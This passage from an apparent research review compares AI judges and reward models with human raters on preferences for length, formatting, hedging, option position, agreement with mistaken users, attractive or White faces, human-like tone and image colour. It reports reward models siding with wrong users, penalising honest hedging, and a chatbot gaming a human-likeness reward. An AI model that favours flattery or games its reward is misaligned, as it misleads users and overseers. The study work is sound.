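The judges favored the longer answer more than people did, by 6.5 points for naturalness, 6.2 each for truthfulness and safety, 3.2 for overall quality and 1.4 for relevance. Ties complicate this ranking. People called 95% of pairs equal on safety, which keeps their share for the longer answer close to 50%, whereas the judges declared ties far less often. When people called a tie but a judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 69% of the time. Overall quality is the fairest test because people called only 14% of those pairs equal. On that criterion, the judges favored the longer answer as often as people did when the lengths differed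 by less than a quarter, but 9.1 points more often when one answer was at least twice as long as the other.

These finished answers differ in much besides length, so the judges may be overvaluing something that accompanies length, such as detail or formatting. Those other differences also help to explain why people chose the longer answer in 54% of English comparisons here but in only a third of Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs. Extra words usually add information in ordinary answers but were mostly padding in the matched pairs.

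### Formatting

Soumik also tested formatting by presenting the same content once as plain prose and once in Markdown, a markup for headings, bold type and lists. Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown, with scores from +0.40 for Llama to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same scale, where zero is neutral. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. Formatting mattered more than length for most of these judges. Claude Sonnet 4 did not favour long answers but scored +0.68 for Markdown.

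Two human annotators judged 30 of the pairs and preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The small human sample could explain the gap between 57% and 73%, but it could not explain the gap between 57% and 97%.

This seems to conflict with the finding that people like lists as much as reward models do, but the two tests differed in several ways. Soumik's pairs combined several kinds of formatting, his judges were general-purpose models, and he had two annotators, while Bharadwaj and colleagues had a large pool of paid raters. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) used a much bigger sample of human choices, from a French website where the public compares chatbots. It found that answers with bold type, lists or emoji were more likely to win, and that bold type had the strongest association with winning. The association for lists fell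 by about 60% once the analysis controlled for the other formatting, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the formatting that appeared with them.

People therefore seem to somewhat prefer formatted answers, but votes on finished answers cannot separate the effect of formatting from the quality of the systems that use it. The evidence on whether AI judges overvalue formatting, and by how much, comes mainly from 30 pairs and two annotators.

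### Hedged answers

A good judge should not punish an honest admission of doubt so heavily that a wrong answer wins. Fein and colleagues tested this by placing "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. Let *C* be a correct answer, *I* an incorrect one, and *U* the added expression of uncertainty. They propose that a judge able to answer the question should score the four combinations in this order:

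$$r(C) \;\ge\; r(C+U) \;\ge\; r(I+U) \;\ge\; r(I)$$

Under the first inequality, a judge can prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged one. Under the last, a wrong answer is less harmful with a warning. Together, the inequalities imply that a hedged correct answer should beat a confident wrong one.

The reward models often broke this order. Across four sets of questions on maths, general knowledge and reasoning, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell by 9.4 points for DeBERTa and by 22.6 to 30.6 points for the four newer models. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, scored a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one on only 26.5% of the maths questions.

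Hedging rarely helped a wrong answer either. On maths, each of the newer models preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer less than 6% of the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on one set of general-knowledge questions, preferring the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time. Even a single judge's penalty for hedging can therefore vary between sets of questions.

In a related test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. A well-calibrated judge would prefer the high-confidence label on questions it gets right and the low-confidence label on questions it gets wrong. The correlation between the preferred label and correctness was at most 0.35, and it was zero for DeBERTa.

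These tests used short answers and one fixed phrase, so they are weak evidence of how reward models score a long answer that expresses doubt about a particular claim. They also did not compare the reward models with human labellers. Labellers may reward confidence even when it is misplaced, and the reward models could be copying that preference, though the penalty is still an error if the standard is correctness.

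### The order of the options

Fein and colleagues found that a reward model can be sensitive to the order of options in a question, even though it scores each answer separately. They put the correct option of multiple-choice questions in each position from A to D and compared accuracy. On maths, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 28 points for DeBERTa and about 8 to 17 points for the newer models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it was under 1 point for Skywork-Llama-8B.

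When the options appeared in a sentence instead, DeBERTa did better if the correct option came last, and the newer models generally did better if it came first. No human baseline is necessary here because an option's position doesn't affect whether it is correct.

Position bias in AI judges may depend on whether they can declare a tie. Soumik's judges could, and they showed almost no preference for either slot when given two identical answers. Zarei and colleagues required judges to choose between two summaries of controlled length, and swapping the summaries reversed the verdict in up to 53% of pairs. The judges usually favoured the summary printed next to the article. Zarei and colleagues think that position decides the verdict when a judge sees little difference in quality and cannot declare a tie. The size of the judge also matters. In tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, the small model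 Qwen2.5-7B picked the first slot in both orders in 46% of comparisons, compared with 2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Agreement with a mistaken user

Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy on questions with a known answer by adding a sentence in which the user suggested an answer. They then measured how often each reward model preferred the suggested answer. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly without a suggestion, because deferring to the user can be reasonable when a model does not know the answer.

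| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a correct user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | Over 99% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Every model agreed with a wrong suggestion on a substantial share of the questions it had previously got right. DeBERTa agreed with the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong.

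The last column suggests that not every change of verdict is deference. Skywork-Llama-8B had picked the correct answer to all these questions, yet it abandoned that answer in 11% of cases after the user endorsed the correct answer. Some of its verdicts evidently change when anything is added to the prompt. The questions a judge "can answer" also include some lucky guesses, since guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, and abandoning a lucky guess is a smaller fault.

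The rates varied widely between subjects. Skywork-Llama-8B favoured agreement with a wrong user on 51% of maths questions but 12% of one set of general-knowledge questions, and AllenAI-Llama-8B did so on 76% and 27%. The maths answers seem to have been results without working, which would be hard for a reward model to check. If so, these judges may rely more on the user's view when they have little other information, much as the AI judges relied on position.

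This test did not include people either, but other evidence suggests that they favour agreement only modestly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to rate how much the answers in three collections of human choices validated the user. The share of comparisons in which people chose the more validating answer exceeded the share in which they chose the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of choices by crowdworkers, by 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, and by 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathers choices from five countries.

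If ties count as half, a margin of 10.6 points corresponds to choosing the more validating answer about 55% of the time. This is close to the 50% Bharadwaj and colleagues found among people and far from the 75–85% they found among AI judges. But these are averages, and the underlying margins vary widely. When a user made an unsound claim about a moral or personal matter, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. An auditor who used Chatbot Arena votes as the human standard would therefore excuse much more agreement with users than one who used Community Alignment.

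An AI judge's instructions can make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge reward agreement. They then trained a small model against judging criteria that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the values had produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. The values were chosen for this purpose, and values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the result shows that judging criteria can increase sycophancy but not how much they usually do.

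Sycophancy in finished chatbots also comes from sources other than judges. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that three open models were already largely sycophantic before preference training began. Shapira and colleagues show that whether a judge then increases sycophancy depends on how common sycophantic answers are among those it scores highest.

### Which preferences go beyond people's

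AI judges favor answers that agree with the user much more than people do. This is their clearest departure from human preference, because the gap is large and people showed almost no preference on the same pairs. There is also good evidence that the older Skywork reward models overvalue padding and jargon. The evidence on vagueness is somewhat weaker, because the only human raters were the researchers. Most AI judges choose long answers more often than people do, but on ordinary answers the difference is usually less than 10 points, and for the newer judges GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro it is less than 4.

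Like people, reward models prefer lists, and they choose sycophantic answers at a similar overall rate. This similarity doesn't make either preference harmless, since a reward model that sides with mistaken users as often as people do is still favoring wrong answers. No one has compared these reward models with people on the same pairs of answers for hedging, so it is unclear whether the models exaggerate a human dislike of hedging or reproduce it.

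Only the preference for length has reversed, and the evidence for that comes from four reward models on maths problems. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that Skywork models favoured padding, while Fein and colleagues found that a later generation of Skywork models penalised it. Newer training data may explain the change, but the two teams also used different questions, and only testing both generations on the same pairs could separate these explanations. A developer who assumes that every judge likes long answers and subtracts points for length would improve DeBERTa but make AllenAI-Llama-8B choose even more wrong answers.

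## Attractive faces, demographic traits and human-like self-description

An image judge can favour a picture for the person in it, just as a text judge can favour an answer for its length or tone. It might prefer any picture that contains people, or only pictures of beautiful people. A judge might also prefer chatbots that talk as if they were human. These preferences are separate, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The preference for beauty is the best documented.

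### Real photographs among generated faces

Before testing AI judges, Mannering and colleagues asked people to rank faces. They analysed answers from 47 participants, each of whom ranked 20 sets of four. The instructions described every face as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

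The hidden photographs help to separate beauty from image quality. A generated face with misshapen eyes is both less attractive and technically worse, so it could rank low for either reason, whereas two real photographs should be about equally realistic. The researchers therefore compared only the two photographs in each set, subtracting the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked one from that of the higher-ranked one. Each participant's average difference tended to be positive under both wordings (*p* = 0.0018 for quality and 0.0006 for aesthetic preference). Faces that participants found trustworthy also ranked somewhat higher. Familiar faces did not, so recognising a celebrity does not seem to explain the result.

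Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so someone who had just ranked a face first may have rated it more generously to be consistent. The photographs may also have differed in lighting or pose. None had the dataset's "blurry" label, but that rules out only an obvious defect.

The link between attractiveness and rank was stronger among participants who ranked by aesthetic preference (*p* = 0.028). The test was one-sided, meaning it covered only a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, so the evidence that wording matters is suggestive at best. Participants who took longer over the survey showed less bias, but the difference was not statistically significant.

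### A simulated leaderboard

Public leaderboards of image generators turn people's choices into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the winner of each contest takes points from the loser. Mannering and colleagues replayed their participants' choices as contests between real and generated faces. One simulation used the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face from each set (average attractiveness ratings of 34 and 68). The other used the more attractive photograph and the less attractive generated face (64 and 54). They ran each simulation 10,000 times with the choices in random order.

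| Participants ranked by | Lead of generated faces when they were more attractive | Lead of generated faces when they were less attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | 117 | 3 |
| Aesthetic preference | 131 | −24 |
| Both groups together | 124 | −12 |

A 124-point lead over real photographs corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons with them. Between the two contests, the generated faces' lead shrank by about 115 points with the quality wording and about 155 with the aesthetic wording. Asking about quality rather than aesthetics therefore seems to have weakened the effect of attractiveness by roughly a quarter.

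The size of the lead is less certain than its direction. The researchers picked the teams using ratings that participants gave after ranking, so they may have picked faces partly because those faces had won. The more attractive of two generated faces is also likely to have fewer visible flaws. The published standard errors of 0.6 points reflect only the shuffling of the same choices, not the uncertainty from having 47 participants. Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as a sign of vulnerability, not as a measurement of any existing leaderboard.

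### Which judges reward attractiveness

In the editing test of 40 facial attributes described earlier, attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score for four of the five preference judges. Every image in this version of the test had the caption "a photo of a face".

| Model | Trained on people's choices between images | Strongest correlate of score | Correlation with attractiveness |
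|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | Attractiveness | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Yes | Attractiveness | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | Attractiveness | 0.52 |
| MPS | Yes | Attractiveness, level with a pointy nose | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Yes | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION-Aesthetics predictor | No | Blond hair (0.37) | Between −0.31 and 0.31 |
| CLIP | No | Heavy make-up (−0.33) | Between −0.27 and 0.27 |

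CLIP is the more informative of the two control models because several of the preference judges started from it. Its scores rose with bushy eyebrows and fell with make-up and lipstick, and attractiveness was not among the five traits most strongly correlated with its scores. The judges' preference for attractive faces therefore seems to come from people's choices rather than from the underlying network.

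The judges may favour more than beauty. PickScore's scores also rose with youth (0.56) and an oval face (0.55), and HPSv2.1's fell with chubbiness (−0.58). Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that an edit meant to make a face more attractive may also make it look younger and thinner. This test cannot separate those effects.

Unedited photographs gave a similar but weaker result. The researchers concentrated on HPSv3, the only one of the five with real photographs in its training data. Attractiveness and score had a correlation of 0.35 in each of two collections, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. The researchers also fitted a LASSO regression, which discards weak predictors as the penalty rises. Attractiveness remained until the penalty reached 0.63, while the last attribute to drop out before it, wearing a hat, did so at 0.25.

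ImageReward's bias was the weakest, and it disappeared when a language model wrote a separate caption for each image. The instructions to ImageReward's annotators emphasized taste less than the instructions used for the other judges. Its weaker bias is consistent with how wording affected the study's participants, but ImageReward was also trained on different images, so it is unclear whether the instructions caused the difference.

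Even ImageReward can score an attractive face above a better-rendered unattractive one. In one example, the researchers generated an attractive face with Stable Diffusion v1.5, a model from 2022. They then gave a blurred copy to GPT-Image-2, released in 2026, and asked for an unattractive version. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the Stable Diffusion image higher, although it had misshapen irises and unnatural teeth.

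### When the prompt asks for an unattractive face

Image generators start from random noise. A method called ReNO adjusts that noise step by step so that the finished picture scores higher with a chosen judge, without changing the generator. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO with HPSv2.1 as the judge and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", making 5,000 images with each of three generators. They then rated the images with a model they had trained to predict attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1.

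After 20 steps, average predicted attractiveness had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 for the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. PixArt-α's HPSv2.1 score also rose, from 0.284 to 0.348, although it should have fallen as the faces stopped matching the prompt, because HPSv2.1 scores the picture and prompt together. The attractiveness predictor agreed with human yes-or-no labels only 81% of the time, but errors at that rate could hardly explain the rise from 0.15 to 0.87.

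In a longer run on 300 images, attractiveness rose whether the prompt specified an unattractive face, an attractive one or just a face. According to a classifier, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male, and nearly all the changes in apparent age made the face look younger.

The team saw similar effects when it retrained Stable Diffusion v1.5 to score higher on HPSv2.1 and a smaller face generator to score higher on PickScore. As training went on, the faces from both models became more attractive, younger and more often female. The generator trained with PickScore also often turned non-white faces white.

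### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from finished scores. If *S* is a judge's original score and *A* the predicted attractiveness of the face, the corrected score is

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

They chose the two β values, which are unrelated to optimisation strength, to minimise

$$\|S - \hat{S}\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat{S})$$

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. In the second, *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing a face's attractiveness helps predict its score, and λ sets the weight given to *I*.

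The researchers generated 10,000 faces with each of five generators, fitted the correction on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 9,000. Across four judges, the correlations between attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

The correction is easy to apply because it does not change the judge, but it treats every link between attractiveness and score as a mistake. Some generated faces are unattractive because they are deformed, and the correction may restore points that the judge rightly deducted. The researchers checked that the correlation fell and that the scores changed little, but not whether the corrected scores agreed better with people's views of image quality. Their test prompts never mentioned attractiveness, so the correction remains untested on the case where HPSv2.1 overrode a request for an unattractive face.

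### Race, gender and sexualised images

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to study other traits of the people in pictures. To measure sexualisation, they combined two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 everyday situations into prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". They optimised images from three generators against several judges, then compared the images before and after using a "not safe for work" classifier and a measure of how much of the visible person, excluding the face, was bare skin.

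PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of flagged images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for women. Some of the women ended up unclothed or in sexualised poses, though the prompts described ordinary activities such as holding a book. The researchers counted every image the classifier graded above "neutral", so the flagged images include mild ones. The classifier might also flag women more readily than men, but the skin measure, which does not depend on that classifier, showed a similar gap.

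A separate experiment tested whether optimisation changes the apparent race or gender of the person in a picture when the prompt specifies neither. The researchers searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. They then optimised the noise to raise a judge's score and classified the person's apparent race and gender again by comparing the new picture with portraits of people who had self-reported those traits.

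Of the people who did not look White at the start, 89.2% looked White at the end with HPSv2, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men.

These starting points were unusual, and a generator might drift back to its default of White faces whenever anything disturbs the noise. To test the direction of the effect, the researchers also minimised the scores. Non-White people then mostly stayed non-White, and with HPSv2 and ImageReward more of the others came to look Black. Simple drift would not reverse like this. However, the race classifier relies on CLIP, which HPSv2's developers also started from, so the classifier may register some changes that people would not see.

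Abdel Magid and colleagues then had the judges score existing pictures from three collections of matched images that differ mainly in race and gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt described the person as "dishonest". VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether a picture shows what the prompt describes, ranked White people highest for flattering descriptions but much lower for unflattering ones. HPSv2 and ImageReward seem to favour White people whatever the prompt, while VQAScore associates race with good or bad character.

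Gender mattered most when the prompt named an occupation. The judges tended to favour the gender that holds most of the jobs in that occupation, in line with US employment statistics. But they scored men higher for many jobs that mostly women do, and did not favour women for jobs that mostly men do. The gaps were smaller in a collection whose pictures included uniforms and workplaces. When a picture shows only a face, the judges may be relying on gender as a cue to whether it fits the job.

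The images are imperfectly matched, since some also differ in earrings, facial hair or background. No human raters scored them, so the study cannot show whether the judges exaggerate people's prejudices or copy them. But a doctor's race or gender does not make a photograph better, so a judge that consistently favors one race or gender is biased even if its annotators shared the preference.

The demographic biases are less uniform than the bias towards attractiveness. HPSv2.1 made portraits more female, while ImageReward made people at work more male. CLIP did not particularly favor attractive faces, but it still turned a third of non-White people White and generally ranked Black people last. CLIP was never trained on people's choices between images, so some racial bias is present even without that training.

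### Pictures with and without people

Every picture in these two studies shows a person, so neither tests whether judges favour the mere presence of people. Neither includes animals with human expressions or clothes. A judge that scores attractive faces above plain ones could still score a portrait and a landscape equally. A controlled test would use a prompt that neither requires nor rules out people or animals, such as "a quiet street", and compare the same scene with and without a person, or with an ordinary animal and a humanised one. Until someone reports such a test, the evidence on faces gives no reason to conclude that image judges favour human content in general.

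### Assistants that sound human

A chatbot can sound human by being chatty, joking, or claiming feelings and experiences it may not have. Most of the evidence concerns people's preferences, and it is mixed.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured human-like tone by asking a small language model, GPT-2, who was likely to have said a text *s*:

$$T(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

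A greeting scores high on human-likeness and computer code scores low. In all five preference datasets, the preferred answers were less human-like on average than the rejected ones. One of the five, UltraFeedback, contains an AI's preferences, so the pattern is not confined to people. The differences were small, with the largest, in PRISM, at about 4%. For greetings, the preferred answers were slightly more human-like, though not significantly so.

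These averages do not show that tone decided the choice. Texts with a more human-like tone also tended to be shorter and less analytical, so raters may have preferred the other texts for their extra content. In one pair, the rejected answer came from a chatbot that claimed to be 30 years old, while the preferred answer came from one that said it was an AI with no physical form. A rater could have chosen the second answer simply because it was true.

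Cheng and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by training a model to sound less human and asking people to compare its answers with the original model's. People preferred the less human version for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some raters liked the original because it was friendly, while another rater disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry".

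The standard tests for reward models may themselves encourage certain preferences. Cheng and colleagues found that in the chat portion of the benchmark RewardBench, the answers marked as better were more human-like. In one of RewardBench's sets of mathematics problems, the word "I" appeared in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones, so a reward model could do well on those problems by penalising that word.

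People's preferences also vary between datasets, as Movva, Milli and colleagues found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025). They held length constant and estimated how various features changed an answer's chance of winning. An informal, expressive tone helped considerably in Chatbot Arena votes, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of the features they compared. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF.

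This partly conflicts with the finding that people prefer less human-like answers everywhere, since both teams used data from Reddit and Chatbot Arena. Controlling for length may explain some of the difference, because chatty answers that lose for being short would no longer make chattiness look unpopular. The teams also measured different things, and joking is only one way to sound human. People wrote the Reddit comments, so we can learn little from them about what readers want from an assistant.

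The strongest controlled evidence that people prefer a human-like manner comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of the model Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which included humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the colder ones, but no more helpful.

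Moderate versions were more appealing than extreme ones, but the advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. An annotator who compares two answers once is like a participant on the first day, so preference data may overstate how much people will like this manner over time. The experiment changed several behaviours together, so it cannot show how people respond to a claim of feelings alone.

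There is little direct evidence on how judges score human-like self-description. Using rewritten pairs of answers, Wang and colleagues found that the reward model Skywork-V2-8B favoured the human-like claim to "continuously learn", but also favoured answers to political questions that opened by stressing that they came from an unbiased AI. None of these studies gave judges and people the same pairs of answers differing only in a claim to have feelings, so it is unknown whether judges overvalue such claims.

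An auditor also cannot infer a judge's preferences from how finished chatbots talk. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa and Ikeda (2026) argue that chatbots usually avoid expressing feelings because of a policy that developers impose through preference training. They reversed this behavior by having models use written criteria to reward themselves for expressing feelings and self-awareness.

When a developer wants a human-like chatbot, the judge may reward only superficial human-likeness. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports that general-purpose AI judges could not reliably tell which conversation was more human-like, so its developers trained a reward model to do this. One version, which scored replies without their context, did reasonably well when tested alone, but a chatbot trained against it learned to produce natural-sounding sentences without regard for logical consistency.

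## Colour, brightness, detail and stillness in image and video judges

Mannering and colleagues measured a preference for attractive faces, which concerns what a picture shows. Judges can also favour how it is shown, such as with strong colours, bright light or a lot of detail, and video judges can favour clips with little movement. HPSv2 and PickScore, two common image judges, have opposite preferences on colour, brightness and detail, so an auditor cannot assume that every judge has the same bias.

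### Measuring colour, brightness and detail

An auditor can compute colour and brightness from the pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, which the HSV colour model (hue, saturation, value) converts into

$$V = \max(R,G,B), \qquad S = \frac{\max(R,G,B) - \min(R,G,B)}{\max(R,G,B)}$$

*V* measures brightness and *S* measures colour saturation. Pure red has a saturation of 1, a pink with half as much green and blue as red has 0.5, and any grey has 0. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) computes hue and saturation for every pixel in this way to build artificial rewards based on colour. A murky night scene can count as highly saturated under this formula, because even an almost black red, with *R* = 0.1 and no green or blue, has a saturation of 1.

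The CIELAB colour space is closer to what people see. It gives each colour a lightness *L*\*, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and two coordinates, *a*\* for its position between green and red and *b*\* for its position between blue and yellow. An auditor can change the lightness without changing *a*\* or *b*\*, or measure vividness as the distance from grey, √(*a*\*² + *b*\*²).

Busy detail is harder to compute, because an edge count would be high for both film grain and a crowded street. Researchers may ask a vision-language model to rate it instead.

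Large vision-language models can be sensitive to brightness when they act as judges. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) proposes testing them by brightening a picture or adjusting its gamma, which mainly changes the midtones. Neither edit adds anything the prompt asked for, so a judge that scores only how well the picture matches the prompt should not raise its score.

Most reward models have no separate entry for any of these attributes. As with length in text, vividness adds to the score if vivid pictures won more often in the training data. VisionReward, a judge of both images and video, makes the weights visible. Its developers collected labels for separate aspects of a picture, such as lighting, colour and detail, and fitted a regression that combines them:

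$$r = \sum_k w_k d_k$$

Here *d*ₖ is the rating for aspect *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight. *Position* argues that VisionReward overemphasises brightness and cheerfulness, and so may penalise deliberately muted or abstract pictures.

### HPSv2 and PickScore

*Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied inpainting, the task of filling in a masked region of a picture. It found that generators trained on HPSv2's choices produced bright, vivid and intricate pictures, while those trained on PickScore's choices produced dim, muted and simple ones. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the study, measured the difference.

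A generator produced 16 candidates for each prompt and masked picture. A judge scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring became a preference pair. The researchers then trained the generator on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred outputs more likely and the rejected ones less likely without consulting a judge during training. They used nine judges and two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. They also built pairs from each candidate's average rank across the judges. GPT-4 rated the resulting pictures for brightness, composition and colour.

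| Generator | Who chose the training pairs | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | Averaged judges | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Averaged judges | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

Training BrushNet on HPSv2's choices led to higher ratings than training it on PickScore's, by 5.7 points for brightness, 8.0 for composition and 10.6 for colour. The differences for FLUX.1 Fill were in the same direction but only about a tenth as large. Training seems to have changed FLUX.1 Fill less in general. In the main comparison, training on PickScore's choices raised the average PickScore by 0.12 for BrushNet and by 0.01 for FLUX.1 Fill.

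The table compares the two judges only with each other and has no ratings for the untrained generators, so it cannot show whether PickScore prefers dim pictures or is just less sensitive to brightness than HPSv2. Training BrushNet on PickScore's choices lowered its average HPSv2 score from 27.51 to 27.32, which is some evidence that the two judges' preferences conflict. But with FLUX.1 Fill, training on either judge's choices raised both scores. Yuan and colleagues also found that the winning and losing pictures in PickScore's training data hardly differed in brightness, composition or colour, which would explain a low sensitivity to brightness better than a preference for dim pictures.

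GPT-4's overall quality ratings suggest that its colour ratings didn't simply reflect how good it judged the pictures to be. BrushNet's pictures had duller colours when it was trained on PickScore's choices than on HPSv2's, but GPT-4 rated them higher overall (82.7 out of 100 against 79.9). FLUX.1 Fill did slightly better with HPSv2 (84.7 against 84.2). Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference between the generators to their styles. They say BrushNet's pictures are already vibrant and training on HPSv2's choices makes them too vibrant, whereas FLUX.1 Fill's are plain and benefit from the extra colour. The harm a bias does therefore depends partly on the generator.

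For FLUX.1 Fill, the averaged judges fall squarely between HPSv2 and PickScore, as Yuan and colleagues describe them. For BrushNet, the average lies about three-quarters of the way from PickScore to HPSv2, probably because several of the other judges have preferences similar to HPSv2's. HPSv3 seems to be one of them. Training BrushNet on HPSv2's choices raised the average HPSv3 score from 5.75 to 5.98, almost as much as training on HPSv3's own choices did (6.01), while training on PickScore's choices left it at 5.75. These scores don't isolate colour, since the chosen pictures may have differed in other ways.

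Like PickScore, the judge UnifiedReward diverges from HPSv2. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that training a generator directly against HPSv2 eventually produces severe oversaturation, while training against UnifiedReward produces unnaturally dark pictures.

### Edits to real photographs

Editing one property of a finished picture tests a judge more directly than training a generator and rating its output. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, made the skin in 210 real photographs of faces up to 15 units lighter or darker on the *L*\* scale. Xu also made the same change everywhere except the skin, rotated all the hues by up to 30 degrees, and blurred the whole picture. Four judges scored every version. Three received the neutral prompt "a photo", and the fourth, LAION-Aesthetics, doesn't use a prompt.

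Xu summarised the results in a fidelity index that combines both directions of change. The index is positive if the altered pictures score lower than the original and negative if they score higher.

| Judge | Skin lightness | Lightness elsewhere | Hue | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | +0.074 | +0.060 | +0.032 | +0.436 |
| PickScore | +0.088 | +0.108 | +0.095 | −0.354 |
| ImageReward | +0.012 | +0.010 | −0.040 | +0.162 |
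| HPSv2 | −0.0008 | −0.0020 | −0.0039 | −0.0132 |

Each judge uses its own scale, so the sizes are not comparable between rows. ImageReward's two lightness figures are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore gave lower scores when skin was made either lighter or darker. On these photographs, neither model simply scored brighter or dimmer pictures higher, and both mostly scored the original photograph above the altered versions. The hue test doesn't measure the effect of colour saturation, because rotating a colour around the *a*\*–*b*\* plane keeps its distance from grey the same.

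PickScore scored strongly blurred photographs above the originals, which fits its apparent tendency to favour pictures with little detail. HPSv2 seems to favour detail, so its scores should have fallen, but they rose as well. Xu calls HPSv2's responses negligible because the numbers are so small, but HPSv2's scores vary little to begin with. In the inpainting study, training BrushNet on HPSv2's choices raised its average HPSv2 score by only about 0.003 on this scale, roughly a quarter of the increase from blurring. HPSv2 may favour busy compositions whether or not they are sharp, or the blur may have hidden noise in the photographs.

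Xu also had each judge pick the best of four versions that differed in skin lightness. On a standard scale of skin tone, HPSv2's picks were 4.3 degrees lighter than random picks, and PickScore's were 3.2 degrees darker. Both differences are in the direction expected from the inpainting study, but they are small. Xu estimates that 26 degrees is about one level on the six-level Fitzpatrick scale of skin types.

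On computer-generated faces the contrast disappeared, and both judges' picks were darker than random ones, by 14.3 degrees for HPSv2 and 5.2 for PickScore. LAION-Aesthetics shifted by 26 degrees towards darker skin on generated faces but showed no measurable shift on real ones. Xu attributes such discrepancies to how the generator renders different skin tones. An auditor who tested only generated pictures could therefore misjudge both the size and the direction of a brightness bias.

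### Deliberately ugly pictures

A bias towards bright, polished pictures does the most damage when a user asks for something else. *Position* tests this with 300 ordinary captions. A vision-language model rewrote each one to request two to four features that VisionReward's labelling guidelines describe as bad, such as poor lighting or a lack of detail. Several generators made one picture from the original caption and another from the rewritten prompt. The judges scored both against the rewritten prompt.

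A large vision-language model chose the picture that better fitted that prompt, and its choices closely matched those of human raters. The table shows how often each judge made the same choice.

| Judge | Chose the better-fitting picture |
|---|---|
| BLIP (not trained on preferences) | 97% |
| CLIP (not trained on preferences) | 91% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 85% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| HPS | 84% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
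| MPS | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

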